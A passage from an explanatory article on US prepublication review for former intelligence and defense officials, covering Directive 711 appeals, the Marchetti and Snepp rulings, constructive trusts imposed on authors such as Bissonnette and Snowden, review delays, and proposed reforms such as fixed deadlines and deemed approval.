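However, the directive requires agencies to document the reason for each decision but not to include it in the reply, so the CIA does not have to tell the officer why it cut a passage. The best defense of this is that an explanation can itself be secret. If reviewers told her that they cut a street name because the CIA still used a house there, they would reveal more than the street name did. But that does not justify withholding the reason for every cut, because reviewers could often name the category of classified information involved, such as foreign government information, without revealing anything else. Bailey wanted the review process to borrow from FOIA, under which Congress had listed the grounds for withholding records and courts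 had settled in detail how agencies should apply them.

Agencies must also keep a record of each case, including the request, the referrals, the final decision and any appeal. They report data to ODNI every year, and ODNI must oversee an audit of each agency at least once every five years. The directive's list of data to track includes page counts, dates, referrals, a summary of the reply and the outcome of any appeal, but it has no separate entry for the reasons for each cut. Slow reviews should therefore be easier to detect from the data than unjustified redactions.

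### Appeal

Suppose the CIA still refuses to let the officer name the town where the raid took place. To appeal under the directive, she must identify the passage, enclose the results of earlier reviews and provide any further sources or other material needed to support her claim that the name is not classified. The official who made the original decision cannot decide the appeal, but another official at the same agency can, even that person's superior. The directive does not require reasons for either decision.

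NSA authors appeal to the chief of the Office of Information Management, which sets the information security standards that the first reviewers apply. Those reviewers also arrange any meetings with lawyers and with the offices whose information is in dispute, and tell the author the result. The appeal is therefore only weakly separated from the first review. But the NSA promises to give reasons when an appeal fails, as far as national security allows, which is more than the directive requires.

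The Defense Department offers a reconsideration before the formal appeal. The parts of the department whose information is at stake review the passage again and may meet with the author, who can also revise and resubmit it. The formal appeal goes to the department's director for counterintelligence, law enforcement and security, who reports to the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Because the director is outside DOPSR's chain of command, the appeal is more independent than the NSA's, though a security official may still favor caution. At the Justice Department, appeals go to the deputy attorney general.

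Defense authors who appeal must show, with exact citations and copies, that the government has officially acknowledged, released or properly declassified the disputed information. The department will not consider an appeal without this evidence, and a list of newspaper articles and books is not enough on its own.

This works well enough for an author who can find the disputed fact in a Pentagon press release. It does not help one who believes a detail never needed protection, because it is trivial or because the reviewer misunderstood it. The problem is worse for facts that were never classified, which the department may cut if it can show a risk to national security. An author cannot prove that the government declassified something it never classified, so she would have to find an official release or acknowledgment. Directive 711 and the NSA's policy both let an author offer other kinds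 of supporting material.

Each agency's decision on appeal is final within the agency. The officer's remaining options are to accept the cut or sue.

### What clearance protects

The CIA describes review as a "safe harbor" from legal liability, but the written protection is narrower. Directive 711 bars intelligence agencies from taking adverse administrative action against an author for publishing material they had approved. For example, the CIA could not revoke an author's security clearance because a passage it had approved later caused trouble.

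The Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, is free to take a different view. ODNI wrote in the directive that the department "would likely consider" whether an agency had approved the disclosure. The directive does not rule out prosecution over an approved passage, but one seems unlikely, since the author could show that the government had read and approved it.

The Defense Department promises that if it later finds protected information in a text it cleared, it will not take administrative or legal action against an author who went through review in good faith, made every required amendment and followed every recommendation. An author who keeps one paragraph that DOPSR only advised her to cut therefore appears to lose this protection for the whole book. The NSA's 2021 policy contains no comparable promise, so NSA authors have to rely on the directive.

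If DOPSR misses classified information in a manuscript, that information stays classified after publication, just as leaked information does, so other former officials still may not repeat it.

Clearance also covers only the text that the agency saw. NSA authors may correct grammar, change the format or delete approved material, but if they add information or context, the agency treats the revised text as new and reviews it in full. Expanding the description of a listening post at an editor's request therefore requires another review. DOPSR wants to see later changes only if they alter or add to the original meaning, and it does not need to see passages unrelated to the author's service or to government information. A former soldier can add a chapter about his divorce without resubmitting the manuscript, but he would have to resubmit it if he added a new account of a raid.

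## Snepp v. United States and the penalties for publishing without review

An author who publishes without clearance can lose everything the work earns, even if it contains no secrets. This penalty dates from 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. A federal appeals court had already decided, in two rulings about Victor Marchetti, what the CIA could keep a former officer from publishing.

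### What the CIA could stop Marchetti from publishing

Marchetti worked at the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. After resigning, he published a novel about a "National Intelligence Agency" and a magazine article criticizing the CIA. He also sent publishers a book outline and an account of his experiences that the government believed contained classified information. In April 1972 the government obtained a temporary order against him without a hearing. A month later, after a trial, a judge ordered him to submit anything he wrote about intelligence, fact or fiction, 30 days before releasing it to anyone.

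Marchetti's defense relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers the CIA's headquarters in Virginia, rejected this defense in *United States v. Marchetti* (Haynsworth, 1972) because Marchetti had learned his secrets in a position of trust and had signed a contract to keep them.

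The ruling also limited the CIA. Marchetti had not given up his right to criticize the agency, so it could withhold approval only for information that was classified and not already public. The court would not enforce the oath he signed when he resigned where it covered unclassified information. The CIA had to respond within 30 days, because undue delay would make the restraint unreasonable. An author could challenge a refusal in court but had to bring the case himself.

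In that challenge, a judge could consider only whether the information was classified and whether an earlier disclosure had made it public, not whether the CIA had been right to classify it. Haynsworth thought judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to tell which trivial-looking facts mattered. Judge Craven agreed with the result but would have let an author try to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a classification was arbitrary.

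Marchetti then wrote his book with John Marks, a former State Department employee, for the publisher Alfred A. Knopf. The CIA demanded 339 deletions but gradually reduced the number to 168. Marchetti, Marks and Knopf sued. Four of the CIA's deputy directors testified that all 168 passages revealed classified information, but for most passages they could not identify who had classified the information. The trial judge wanted proof that an official had consciously decided to classify each fact. He found it for 26 of the 168 passages.

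Haynsworth (1975), in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, sent the case back because the trial judge had required too much proof from the government. Courts presume that officials do their duty, so the government had to show only that the information was of a kind officials were required to classify and that it appeared in a document with a classification stamp.

The first of these requirements helped authors. Under the 1972 ruling, the CIA could block a passage because it was classified, however weak the reason for classifying it. From 1975 the information also had to qualify for classification under the president's rules. Congress had amended the Freedom of Information Act in October 1974 to let judges check whether officials had properly classified a record, and it would have made little sense to forbid Marchetti to print a fact that any citizen could force the CIA to release.

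Other parts of the 1975 ruling helped the CIA. Haynsworth held that only official disclosure could put a secret in the public domain, because he did not want officials to leak a secret and then cite the leak as permission to publish it. Marchetti and Marks had offered five magazine articles to show that some of their information was already public, but Marks had refused five times to say whether he was the anonymous source. Haynsworth also held that courts should presume that someone as senior as Marchetti had known all the important information he had access to. This made it hard for Marchetti to argue that he had learned a fact only after he left.

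Both rulings concerned secrets that the government wanted to keep out of print. Neither settled what a court should do when an author publishes without submitting the book for review and the government does not claim that it contains secrets.

### Snepp's book

Snepp joined the CIA in September 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency or about intelligence generally "without specific prior approval by the Agency". He served in South Vietnam for about four and a half years, until the American evacuation of April 1975. He thought the CIA had handled the evacuation badly and had left behind Vietnamese who worked for it. He pressed the agency to study what went wrong, but it did not produce the report he wanted. By the time he resigned in January 1976, he had made a deal with a publisher and taken an advance.

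Snepp led CIA director Stansfield Turner and one of the agency's lawyers to believe that he would submit the manuscript. The trial judge's ruling, *United States v. Snepp* (Lewis, 1978), found that he did not intend to. Snepp was negotiating with Random House on park benches, in restaurants and in a public library to keep the agency from finding out. The CIA had considered asking a court to stop the book, but there was evidence that it held back because it believed him.

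Random House published *Decent Interval* in November 1977. In the book, Snepp criticized the evacuation and accused the CIA of distorting its intelligence reports from Vietnam and giving false information to journalists. The government sued him in February 1978. By then he had received about $60,000 in advances, and his contract also entitled him to royalties.

Snepp's lawyers asked the government in writing whether it contended that the book contained classified information, or anything about the CIA or intelligence that the agency had not made public. The government answered that, for the purpose of the lawsuit, it did not. This spared it from having to identify a secret in court and thereby confirm it. But because of this answer, the judge stopped Snepp's lawyers from exploring whether the CIA considered anything in the book classified, so Snepp could not establish that it contained no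 secrets.

Lewis decided that the important facts were not in dispute, dismissed the jury and ruled for the government. He ordered Snepp to submit his future writing about intelligence for review and imposed a constructive trust on the income from *Decent Interval*. A constructive trust is a court order that treats the profits of a breach of trust as belonging to the wronged party. The trust covered the advances, the royalties, and any money from serialization or a film.

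On appeal, Winter (1979), in *United States v. Snepp*, upheld the order about future writing but removed the constructive trust. He accepted that Snepp had a fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty stricter than a contractual promise) to protect the CIA's secrets. But he held that Snepp's duty to submit unclassified material was only contractual, because Snepp had a constitutional right to publish it. The government could therefore recover nominal damages, a token sum for the breach, and also punitive damages if it persuaded a jury that Snepp had deceived the CIA.

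Snepp had also complained that the government was singling him out because his book was critical. The government admitted that two other former employees had published books about the CIA without review and that it had done nothing to stop them. Winter replied that Snepp had not shown those books to be friendlier. He also knew of no authority for using this criminal-law defense in a civil case.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

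On February 19, 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court restored the constructive trust in *Snepp v. United States*, an unsigned opinion from which three justices dissented. The majority first noted that Snepp's agreement opened with his acknowledgment that he was entering "a position of trust", and that he had conceded having frequent access to secrets. The majority thought his work alone could have created a relationship of trust, even if he had signed nothing.

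The Court then treated the duty to submit manuscripts as part of Snepp's relationship of trust with the CIA. Snepp had promised not to reveal classified information and not to publish anything about the agency without approval. The second promise protected the first, because the CIA could check a manuscript only if it saw it. By withholding his, Snepp put the secrets he knew at risk of disclosure, and it did not matter whether any of them appeared in the book. The outcome depended largely on this reasoning, because Judge Winter had treated the two promises as different kinds of duty.

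The majority gave two reasons why an unreviewed book could do harm even if it contained no secrets. The first was the usual argument for review, that a former officer cannot judge alone which facts are dangerous. The second was that foreign agents and intelligence services may stop cooperating if they think the CIA cannot control what its people publish. Turner had testified that over the previous six to nine months a number of sources had stopped working with the agency, and that several foreign services had complained. If he was right about the cause, even a book without secrets can do damage by showing that an officer can ignore the rules.

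The majority thought ordinary damages were no use because nobody could put a figure on the harm from publishing without review. The majority also thought token damages would deter no one. Punitive damages were uncertain, and winning them might require a jury trial in which the defense demanded evidence about the CIA's confidential work, so the agency might prefer to drop the case.

A constructive trust avoided both problems. The government would have to prove only that the author had a duty to submit the work for review and did not, and the author would lose no more than his profits from the breach. The majority called the remedy "swift and sure" and considered it fair to both sides, because an author who obtained clearance could publish without fear of liability.

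Snepp mainly argued that the agreement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in the third footnote of its opinion. It said that Snepp had signed voluntarily, that the government had a compelling interest both in secrecy and in "the appearance of confidentiality", and that the agreement was "a reasonable means for protecting this vital interest". It added that the CIA could have placed reasonable restrictions on its employees' speech even without an agreement. Four decades later, the judges in *Edgar v. Haines* rejected a challenge to the whole review system on the basis of this footnote.

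### Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, argued that Snepp's profits did not come from his breach. If Snepp had submitted *Decent Interval* for review, the CIA could have cut only classified material. By the government's account the book contained none, so the agency would have had to clear it unchanged, and Snepp would have earned the same money. A constructive trust is meant to take away gains that a person made only because of a wrong. Stevens wrote that the government would be the party unjustly enriched in this case.

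Stevens also found no basis for the remedy in a statute, in Snepp's agreements or in the common law. The agreements mentioned criminal penalties and dismissal, but not the loss of royalties. An employee who sells his employer's secrets has to hand over the proceeds, but Stevens knew of no rule that imposed the same penalty for publishing non-secret material without asking permission.

Stevens thought the closest comparison in private law was a promise not to compete with a former employer, which also protects confidential information indirectly by restricting more than the use of that information. Courts apply a "rule of reason" to these promises. The restriction must be necessary to protect a legitimate interest, the public interest must not outweigh that interest, and the restriction must not last longer or reach further than the employer needs. Snepp's promise covered everything he might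 write about intelligence for the rest of his life, and Stevens noted that courts had refused to enforce most restrictions of indefinite length and scope. The majority answered that this body of law exists to preserve competition and does not apply to an agency with a legal duty to protect its sources.

Stevens also doubted the evidence of harm. Turner had blamed "a number of incidents", not only Snepp's book. The trial judge had stopped the defense from asking which other authors he meant or whether any particular source had quit because of Snepp. Turner had said the harmful publications mainly identified sources and methods, which Snepp said he had taken care to leave out. If foreign services were alarmed by books that contained secrets, their alarm is weak evidence of the effect of a book without them.

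Stevens's last objection to the remedy was that it enforced a prior restraint. A reviewer looking for secrets in a critical book might misuse the power to delay it, or persuade the author to soften it more than secrecy required. Even without misuse, an author who knows the agency will read the text first may write more cautiously. Stevens was "not prepared to say that the restraint is necessarily intolerable", given the need for an effective intelligence service, but he thought the Court should not have settled the question without full briefing and argument.

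The U.S. Supreme Court's procedure in the case was strange. Snepp had asked the Court to review the order covering his future writing. The government opposed his request and filed its own, which the Court was to consider only if it granted Snepp's, saying that the remedy it already had appeared to be "sufficient in this case". Without hearing oral argument, the Court granted both requests, dismissed Snepp's arguments in a footnote and gave the government the stronger remedy. Stevens could find no earlier case in which the Court had done this.

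Stevens was probably right about the profits. The majority justified the constructive trust mostly as a deterrent, and deterrence is normally the purpose of punitive damages, as Winter had pointed out. The most useful reply came from Judge Walter Hoffman, who had dissented from Winter's ruling. He noted that the government had never stated that the book was free of classified information. It had only declined to raise the issue, and proving in court that a passage was secret would have confirmed to everyone that it was true. That is a good reason not to make the government prove its secrets in public, but a weaker one for taking all of an author's profits when the government has not shown even a judge that the book contains a secret, since a judge could read the disputed passages in private. Haynsworth had done so with some of Marchetti's, although he worried that judges' offices were not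 secure enough for such material.

### Authors who had to give up their earnings

Some newer agreements address one of Stevens's objections by specifying who gets the money. The CIA agreements that Edward Snowden signed between 2005 and 2009 assign to the government all royalties from anything published in breach of the duty to submit. His NSA agreements are narrower, assigning only income from unauthorized disclosure of "protected information", which is either classified or awaiting a classification decision. A Defense Department agreement signed by Matthew Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL, covered payments from unauthorized disclosure of classified information. If a former Defense employee published an unreviewed book with no secrets in it, the government would probably still have to rely on *Snepp* to claim the proceeds.

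The former CIA officer who writes as "Ishmael Jones" published *The Human Factor*, a book critical of the agency, after its reviewers refused permission. He argued that he had disclosed nothing classified and that the CIA had broken the agreement first by not reviewing his manuscript in good faith. He never got to test the second claim, because the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against him in June 2011 and a magistrate judge barred him that November from demanding evidence from the government. In April 2012, in *United States v. Jones*, the court imposed a constructive trust and a permanent injunction against further breaches. It is unclear how much money the government recovered.

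Prosecutors argued that Jones should have sued for permission to publish. *Pre-Publication Review as a Secrecy Battleground*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that Anthony Shaffer had brought such a suit over his Afghanistan memoir, and that the government was refusing to let him see its original text.

In another footnote, the *Snepp* majority wrote that if Snepp and the CIA could not agree on changes, the agency would have had to ask a court to stop publication. The Fourth Circuit nonetheless kept its rule from *Marchetti* that the author must sue. In 1990, in a later case involving Snepp, it held that only a court's declaration could take the place of CIA clearance. An author who believes that a refusal is unjustified must therefore win in court before publishing. The same seems to apply to an author whose agency does not answer.

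Bissonnette paid the largest known sum. He took part in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden and described it the next year in *No Easy Day*, under the name Mark Owen. He did not submit the book for review, and later said his lawyer had told him he did not need to. In August 2016 he agreed to give up all his proceeds from the book, which were $6.64 million according to court papers cited in GBH's *Former Navy SEAL Settles With Authorities Over Bin Laden Raid Book* (2016). He also owed $100,000 from talks in which he had used uncleared slides. The Christian Science Monitor's *Matt Bissonnette settles 'No Easy Day' case for $6.6M* reported that he had 30 days to pay for the talks and four years to pay most of the rest. He owed another $180,000 from consulting work, according to Courthouse News' *Navy SEAL Settles With Feds on Bin Laden Book*, for a total of about $6.9 million.

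The agreement also ended a criminal investigation (The Washington Times, 2016), and prosecutors filed no charges. That gave Bissonnette a strong reason to settle, whatever he thought of the civil case. In the settlement, as quoted in *US Settles Case With Matt Bissonnette, Author of Controversial Bin Laden Book* (Fishel, 2016), he acknowledged that he had "breached his fiduciary duties". The *Snepp* majority had based such a duty on the unusual degree of trust in a CIA officer's job. Because Bissonnette settled, his case did not test whether the same reasoning applies to a member of the armed forces. He submitted his other book, *No Hero*, for review.

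Bissonnette's lawyer, Robert Luskin, complained that many current and former officials had boasted about the raid, which also featured in a *New Yorker* article and the film *Zero Dark Thirty*. Snepp had similarly complained that the government let other authors go unpunished. Enforcement can therefore look arbitrary, though an official who talks to a screenwriter may have had permission.

Snowden, a former CIA employee and NSA contractor, had given journalists documents about the government's mass surveillance programs in 2013. In September 2019 he published his memoir, *Permanent Record*, without review, and the government sued him that month. He replied that the agencies would never have reviewed the book fairly or within a reasonable time, and that the government was punishing him for his views. In *United States v. Snowden* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of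 Virginia refused to consider either defense. Because he had not submitted the book, there was no agency decision to review, and the judge would have had to guess how the agencies would have behaved. He also could not obtain evidence from the government to support these claims.

The judge also rejected Snowden's suggestion that only a first disclosure counts, since a person can disclose something that others have already disclosed. He held that Snowden had broken his agreements through talks at a TED conference, a trade fair and two universities, where he showed at least one slide marked Top Secret.

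In September 2020 the court entered judgment for more than $5.2 million, covering the memoir and 56 speeches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Obtains Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction Against Edward Snowden* (2020). The constructive trust also applies to anything he earns from them later. Snowden was living in Russia, and his lawyer told the Associated Press that he could still fight efforts to collect the money (*$5 million judgement imposed on Snowden for book, speeches*). The lawyer described the judgment as only Snowden's acknowledgment of what the court would have awarded anyway.

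The government also sued John Bolton over his White House memoir in 2020 but dropped the case in 2021. It seems to have filed no new suit for an author's profits in 2025 or 2026, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. The Trump administration has brought criminal cases against former officials. In October 2026, for example, prosecutors accused James Comey, the former FBI director, of disclosing national defense information in 2016, according to Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak*. To win such a case, prosecutors must prove that a disclosure was criminal, whereas the government can win a suit like the one against Snepp without showing that the author revealed a secret.

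### Whom the penalty deters

A constructive trust works best against someone like Bissonnette, who had a bestseller and lived within reach of American courts. Review takes time and may require such an author to cut some passages, whereas publishing without clearance can mean losing all the book's income. The threat also applies to authors who are certain their books are harmless. It adds most to the criminal law in these cases, because that law already punishes people who publish certain kinds of classified information.

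The size of the penalty depends on how well the book sells. Bissonnette gave up more than 100 times what Snepp had received in advances, and the government did not have to prove that either book contained a secret. An obscure memoir that exposed a foreign agent might earn a few thousand dollars, and its author would lose only that. The majority in *Snepp* wrote that a constructive trust fits the relief to "the dimensions of the wrong", but an author's earnings are a poor measure of the damage to intelligence work.

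Losing royalties may not deter someone who writes mainly to inform the public, as Snepp said he had done about Vietnam. Collecting from an author abroad can also be hard, as Snowden's case shows. Publishers can also keep their own share of the revenue. The government named Snowden's publishers as parties so that the court could reach money they owed him, but it made no claims against them and did not try to stop them from selling *Permanent Record*.

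The remedy also comes too late to protect a secret. If the government learns of a manuscript in time, it can ask a court to block publication until the author submits it for review, as it did with Marchetti. Winter thought the CIA would certainly have won such an order if Snepp had not misled the agency. Once a book is on sale, a court can order the author to submit future work and can punish disobedience as contempt.

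Much of the writing that former officials must submit earns no money, so if a retired officer posts an unreviewed essay on a free website, the government has no profits to seize. It could seek a court order covering her future writing, or prosecute her if the essay revealed classified information. But William Colby, a former CIA director, explained in a letter used at Snepp's trial that prosecutors often could not bring such cases, because a trial would require them to confirm the secret or reveal more.

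## How long review takes and why

Authors who want to avoid penalties must wait for the agency's answer, which often takes far longer than the agency's target. According to a 2021 federal appeals court decision, the CIA aimed to answer within 30 days, the NSA within 25 business days, and the Defense Department within 10 or 30 working days, depending on the work. The Justice Department's rule requires a substantive response within 30 working days.

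The CIA's 30-day target was only a general rule. Its regulation, quoted in a chart in Just Security's *Prepublication Review Process*, said that longer and more complex submissions "may require a longer period of time for review", an exception that could cover most books. The CIA's current web page gives no target. It says that manuscripts may take anywhere from days to months, and that even a resume may take several weeks or more. The DIA estimates up to 15 business days for short items such as op-eds, up to 20 for technical items, and about 30 to 90 for manuscripts.

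### Measured times

CIA reviews used to be quick. In 1983 Charles Wilson, then chairman of the review board, told Congress that the average review took 13 days and that the board met its 30-day limit in nearly every case, according to *Edgar et al v. Coats et al*.

The best-known recent figure comes from a draft report by the CIA's inspector general. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2019), a University of Pennsylvania institute that filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in *Edgar*, identified the report as *Protecting Secrets*, from 2017. The Intercept reported that the average book took the CIA a year, but the draft gives more than a year as the projected time for newly received books, because of their complexity and a large backlog. This is a forecast rather than an average of completed reviews, and its accuracy would depend on whether the backlog grew or shrank. There seems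 to be no comparable public figure for later years.

The dates in individual cases are firmer.

| Author and work | Where the author had worked | Wait for the first full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar, book on surveillance | ODNI | 94 days (2016–17) |
| Richard Immerman, history of the CIA | ODNI | 168 days (2013) |
| Melvin Goodman, memoir | CIA | 11 months (2017) |
| Mark Fallon, book on interrogation | Naval Criminal Investigative Service | 233 days (2017) |
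| Mark Fallon, co-written book chapter | Naval Criminal Investigative Service | 185 days (2018–19) |
| Nada Bakos, book | CIA | Reportedly almost two years |
| James Comey, memoir | FBI | Seven weeks |
| Hillary Clinton, memoir | State Department | Eight weeks |

Edgar, Immerman, Goodman and Fallon later sued, and Bakos complained in the *Washington Post*, so their waits were probably longer than usual. Goodman has submitted nine books to the CIA, and most of those reviews took less than two months.

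Fallon lost money and readers because of the delay. He had planned to publish in March 2017, early in the first Trump administration, when officials were again discussing torture. He emailed the reviewing official at least eight times before that date, but the book did not come out until October. He had to cancel events and pay extra for fast editing, and his publisher told him that books by government officials were "not worth it".

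Fallon wrote his later chapter for a volume organized by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which held a conference in September 2018 for contributors to criticize one another's drafts. He could not show his draft to anyone because it was still under review. Two other contributors, Katherine Newell and David Luban, could share only a one-paragraph abstract of theirs.

Delay also affects what readers see, because authors accept cuts they think are wrong rather than wait longer. Edgar had already moved his publication date from spring to fall and feared that his analysis would become outdated, so he did not contest the cuts. Fallon accepted all 113 cuts to his text. Immerman contested his and won back about 80 percent of the deleted material through an appeal and a meeting with CIA reviewers, but this brought the process to ten months, and he then gave up on the rest. If his case is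 any guide, authors who cannot wait lose a good deal of text that the agencies would have restored.

### Faster reviews for senior officials

Comey waited seven weeks and Clinton eight, according to the Knight Institute's *The Government's Own Documents Show that Prepublication Review is Broken*. The Intercept gave the figures the other way round, but the Knight Institute had obtained the documents and later repeated its version. Either way, both heard back within two months, while Fallon waited nearly eight months. Reviewers apparently removed "very little" from Comey's book, according to Just Security's *Comey’s Book and Prepublication Review*.

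These waits are hard to compare because the books went through different agencies and may have contained different amounts of sensitive material. State Department emails are better evidence of special treatment. In March 2014 an official warned colleagues reviewing Clinton's memoir, *Hard Choices*, that the office was "under great pressure to turn this around quickly" and that slow reviewers might get a call from a senior official. Judicial Watch's *State Department Documents Reveal Rushed Approval of Hillary Clinton Memoir* adds that staff had three working days to review the chapter on the attack in Benghazi. Judicial Watch is a conservative group hostile to Clinton, but the Knight Institute also quotes the warning.

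A staffer for former CIA director Leon Panetta asked the agency's board to review his memoir quickly, pointing out that Panetta "lauds and praises the Agency" in it. The staffer later thanked the board for "moving mountains", according to Krishnan in *New Documents Point to Special Treatment for Favored Officials*. Panetta's fame apparently got his book quicker attention but not an easy review, and he grew so frustrated that he considered publishing without clearance.

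The CIA has also exempted some current or former employees from prepublication review because of their record of complying with it. The ACLU suspected that these exemptions favored authors friendly to the agency and asked a court to make the CIA name the exempted employees. The court refused in November 2021, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *ACLU v. CIA (pre-publication review FOIA)*, so outsiders cannot check whether the suspicion was correct.

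An agency has good reasons to review some works out of turn. An op-ed about current events, for example, should probably go ahead of a memoir. But the Knight Institute found no official guidance on who should get special treatment, and concluded that the choice appeared personal and arbitrary.

### Why reviews run late

The simplest cause of delay is the volume of submissions. By 2014 the CIA's board was reading about 400 pages a day, and the inspector general found it struggling with timeliness and, to some extent, quality. The plaintiffs in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* suggested that staffing had not kept up with submissions, though they gave no staff numbers. Resumes add to the load, and the CIA now asks people to submit no more than two a year. The DIA reviews its own official products before personal works such as retirees' memoirs. It also warns that staff shortages and lapses in government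 funding can delay reviews.

The Defense Department's review office finished its own review of Fallon's book in a week, and the other seven months went to referrals, so a heavy workload at the office does not explain his wait. The official in charge would not tell him which agencies had the manuscript. Immerman waited almost three months to learn that ODNI had sent part of his book to the CIA. The CIA referred one of Goodman's books to other departments, which were even slower than the CIA.

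Agencies that receive referrals have little reason to hurry. The author is often not their former employee and usually cannot contact them, so complaints go to the agency that sent the manuscript. Reviewers may also be blamed for approving a passage that later causes harm, but they are rarely blamed for being slow.

Challenging a cut can add months to a review. Goodman often sent the CIA written requests to reconsider its cuts, and the agency typically did not reply. Michael Richter, a former DIA and ODNI officer, waited more than seven months for the Defense Department to decide an appeal about a single sentence. Although the CIA had demanded the cut, Richter could appeal only to the Defense Department, which could ask the CIA to reconsider but apparently did not have to.

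Finally, agencies lose almost nothing by being late. An author who gets no answer cannot safely publish, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts. An agency could therefore hold back a book it disliked without identifying any secrets in it, as critics say the White House did with John Bolton's memoir.

Some authors respond to delays by skipping review. Goodman published several urgent op-eds without submitting them because he was confident that they contained nothing classified. The CIA sent him at least six letters reminding him of his duty to submit his writing, and in one, from 2009, it said it was consulting the Justice Department about legal remedies. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee acknowledged a perception that review was slow and unfair, and thought this might be partly why some people were "opting out", according to the Federation of American Scientists.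 Slow review can therefore weaken the protection of secrets, because no reviewer checks these people's writing before it is published.

### Directive 711's clock for a book

Directive 711 set common time targets for the intelligence agencies in 2024. For a book, the agency that receives the manuscript should refer it to other agencies within 15 days, those agencies should reply within 45 days, and the first agency should finish within 90 days of receiving it. For most shorter works, the targets are 10, 15 and 30 business days. Letters to the editor and other short, urgent pieces have no numerical target, but agencies must handle them as quickly as practicable.

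The text, reprinted in ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025), is unclear about whether the limits for books are in calendar or business days. The DIA counts the 90 days as business days in its estimate, making the limit about 18 weeks, five weeks longer than 90 calendar days. Edgar's book would have met the target if it was in business days but missed it by four days if it was in calendar days.

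Suppose a retired officer submits a memoir to the CIA, which refers a chapter to the NSA on day 15. If the NSA replies on day 60, its deadline, the CIA has 30 days left to settle any disputed wording and write its answer, which is probably enough.

Now suppose the NSA's reviewer notices on day 60 that one page describes a US spy satellite operated by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). Even if the CIA sends the page to the NRO that same day, the NRO has until day 105 to reply. If it takes all 45 days, the review will be 15 days late before the CIA writes its answer, even though the NSA and the NRO both met their deadlines. If the CIA takes another 15 days to make the second referral, the NRO's reply may not arrive until day 120.

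To have every reply by day 90, the CIA would have to make its last referral by day 45, before the NSA's reply is due. The schedule works only if the CIA's first readers spot every agency with an interest in the book at the start. This is hard, since the CIA consults the NSA's experts to catch things its own readers may miss.

If the NRO misses its target, it only has to notify the CIA every 30 days until it finishes. The CIA must wait and send a single reply, so it cannot reduce the harm of the delay by clearing the rest of the book on day 90. After 30 business days, the CIA must tell the author the reason for the delay, and then update her every four weeks. The DIA promises updates only every 30 business days, less often than the directive requires. The directive sets no time limit for agencies outside the intelligence community.

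The directive also requires agencies only to "strive" to meet its targets. Just Security pointed out that some agencies already had stricter deadlines but routinely missed them. The directive's 90-day target for books is more realistic than the CIA's old 30-day one, and it could help authors plan if somebody checked whether agencies met it.

The directive required ODNI's chief operating officer to report to the Director of National Intelligence by July 12, 2025, and again a year later, on how the policy was working. But the directive's list of yearly data for ODNI does not include the date a consulted agency replied, so ODNI might not be able to tell which agency had delayed a book.

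The directive does not require ODNI to publish the reports or the data. In its 2022 reform plan, the Knight Institute had proposed a public database of all submissions, omitting authors' names and titles until publication. Once books were out, outsiders could compare senior officials' waits with everyone else's.

### Deadlines with consequences

The Supreme Court has required prompt decisions from other government censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The Court held that a censor has a short, specified time to either license a film or go to court to stop its showing. The censor must also prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film, and the court must decide quickly. The justices worried that a slow and costly process could discourage people from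 showing films that the state had no right to ban.

Under the 1972 ruling in Marchetti's case, a former CIA officer has to sue to challenge the agency's censorship of her writing, whereas a film censor has to go to court to block a film. Many authors lack the money or time to sue.

The Knight Institute proposed fixed deadlines of three days for manuscripts under 1,500 words, 14 days for those of up to 10,000 words, and 30 days for anything longer. If one agency consulted another, the second would have as much time as if the author had submitted the work to it directly. An agency that missed its deadline could not claim the author's royalties, revoke her clearance, or otherwise punish her for failing to complete review. She could also get a court order requiring an answer within seven days and recover her legal fees.

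Some reformers would go further and adopt deemed approval, under which a writing counts as cleared if the reviewer misses the deadline. Just Security described this as similar to giving up the penalties for skipping review, but the two differ when a text contains a real secret. Suppose the CIA has not answered by day 30 because its expert on one country is on leave, and the officer's book names a town there where one of the agency's sources still lives. Under deemed approval, she could publish the town's name as if the CIA had cleared it. Under the Knight Institute's plan, the government would give up only the penalties for skipping review, so the name would remain classified and she could still face prosecution for disclosing it.

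That difference protects the author's readers and the government's legal position better than it protects the source. The threat of prosecution does not deter an author who has no idea that the town matters, so she might publish in good faith under either rule. A missed deadline could therefore release a real secret under the Knight Institute's plan too, though the risk is smaller because an author with doubts would have good reason to wait.

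For books, an agency would usually have time to prevent the harm. Fallon's book took two months to appear after clearance, even though he paid extra to speed up the editing. In that time the CIA could finish reading, ask the author to remove the town and, if she refused, seek a court order as it did against Marchetti. An op-ed can appear within hours, so the agency would not have time to take these steps after a three-day deadline. But a reviewer can read 1,500 words in a few minutes, and the main difficulty would be getting a second agency to answer quickly.

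A strict deadline could also make reviewers more cautious. An agency that expected to lose control of a manuscript after 30 days could reject every doubtful passage just before the deadline, so authors would get faster answers but have more text cut. Agencies with large backlogs would be most tempted to do this. The Knight Institute's plan partly addresses the problem by reducing the number of people and texts subject to review, requiring agencies to give reasons for cuts, and funding review separately from public-records work. Without those changes, deadlines might help authors little.

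The seven-day court order is probably the best part of the plan, because it forces the agency to answer before anything is released. Deemed approval is hard to justify for a memoir about recent operations, where one missed page could expose a source. It makes more sense for an op-ed based on published material, which is unlikely to contain a secret and may be worthless to its author a week later.

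## Redactions said to protect reputations or policies instead of secrets

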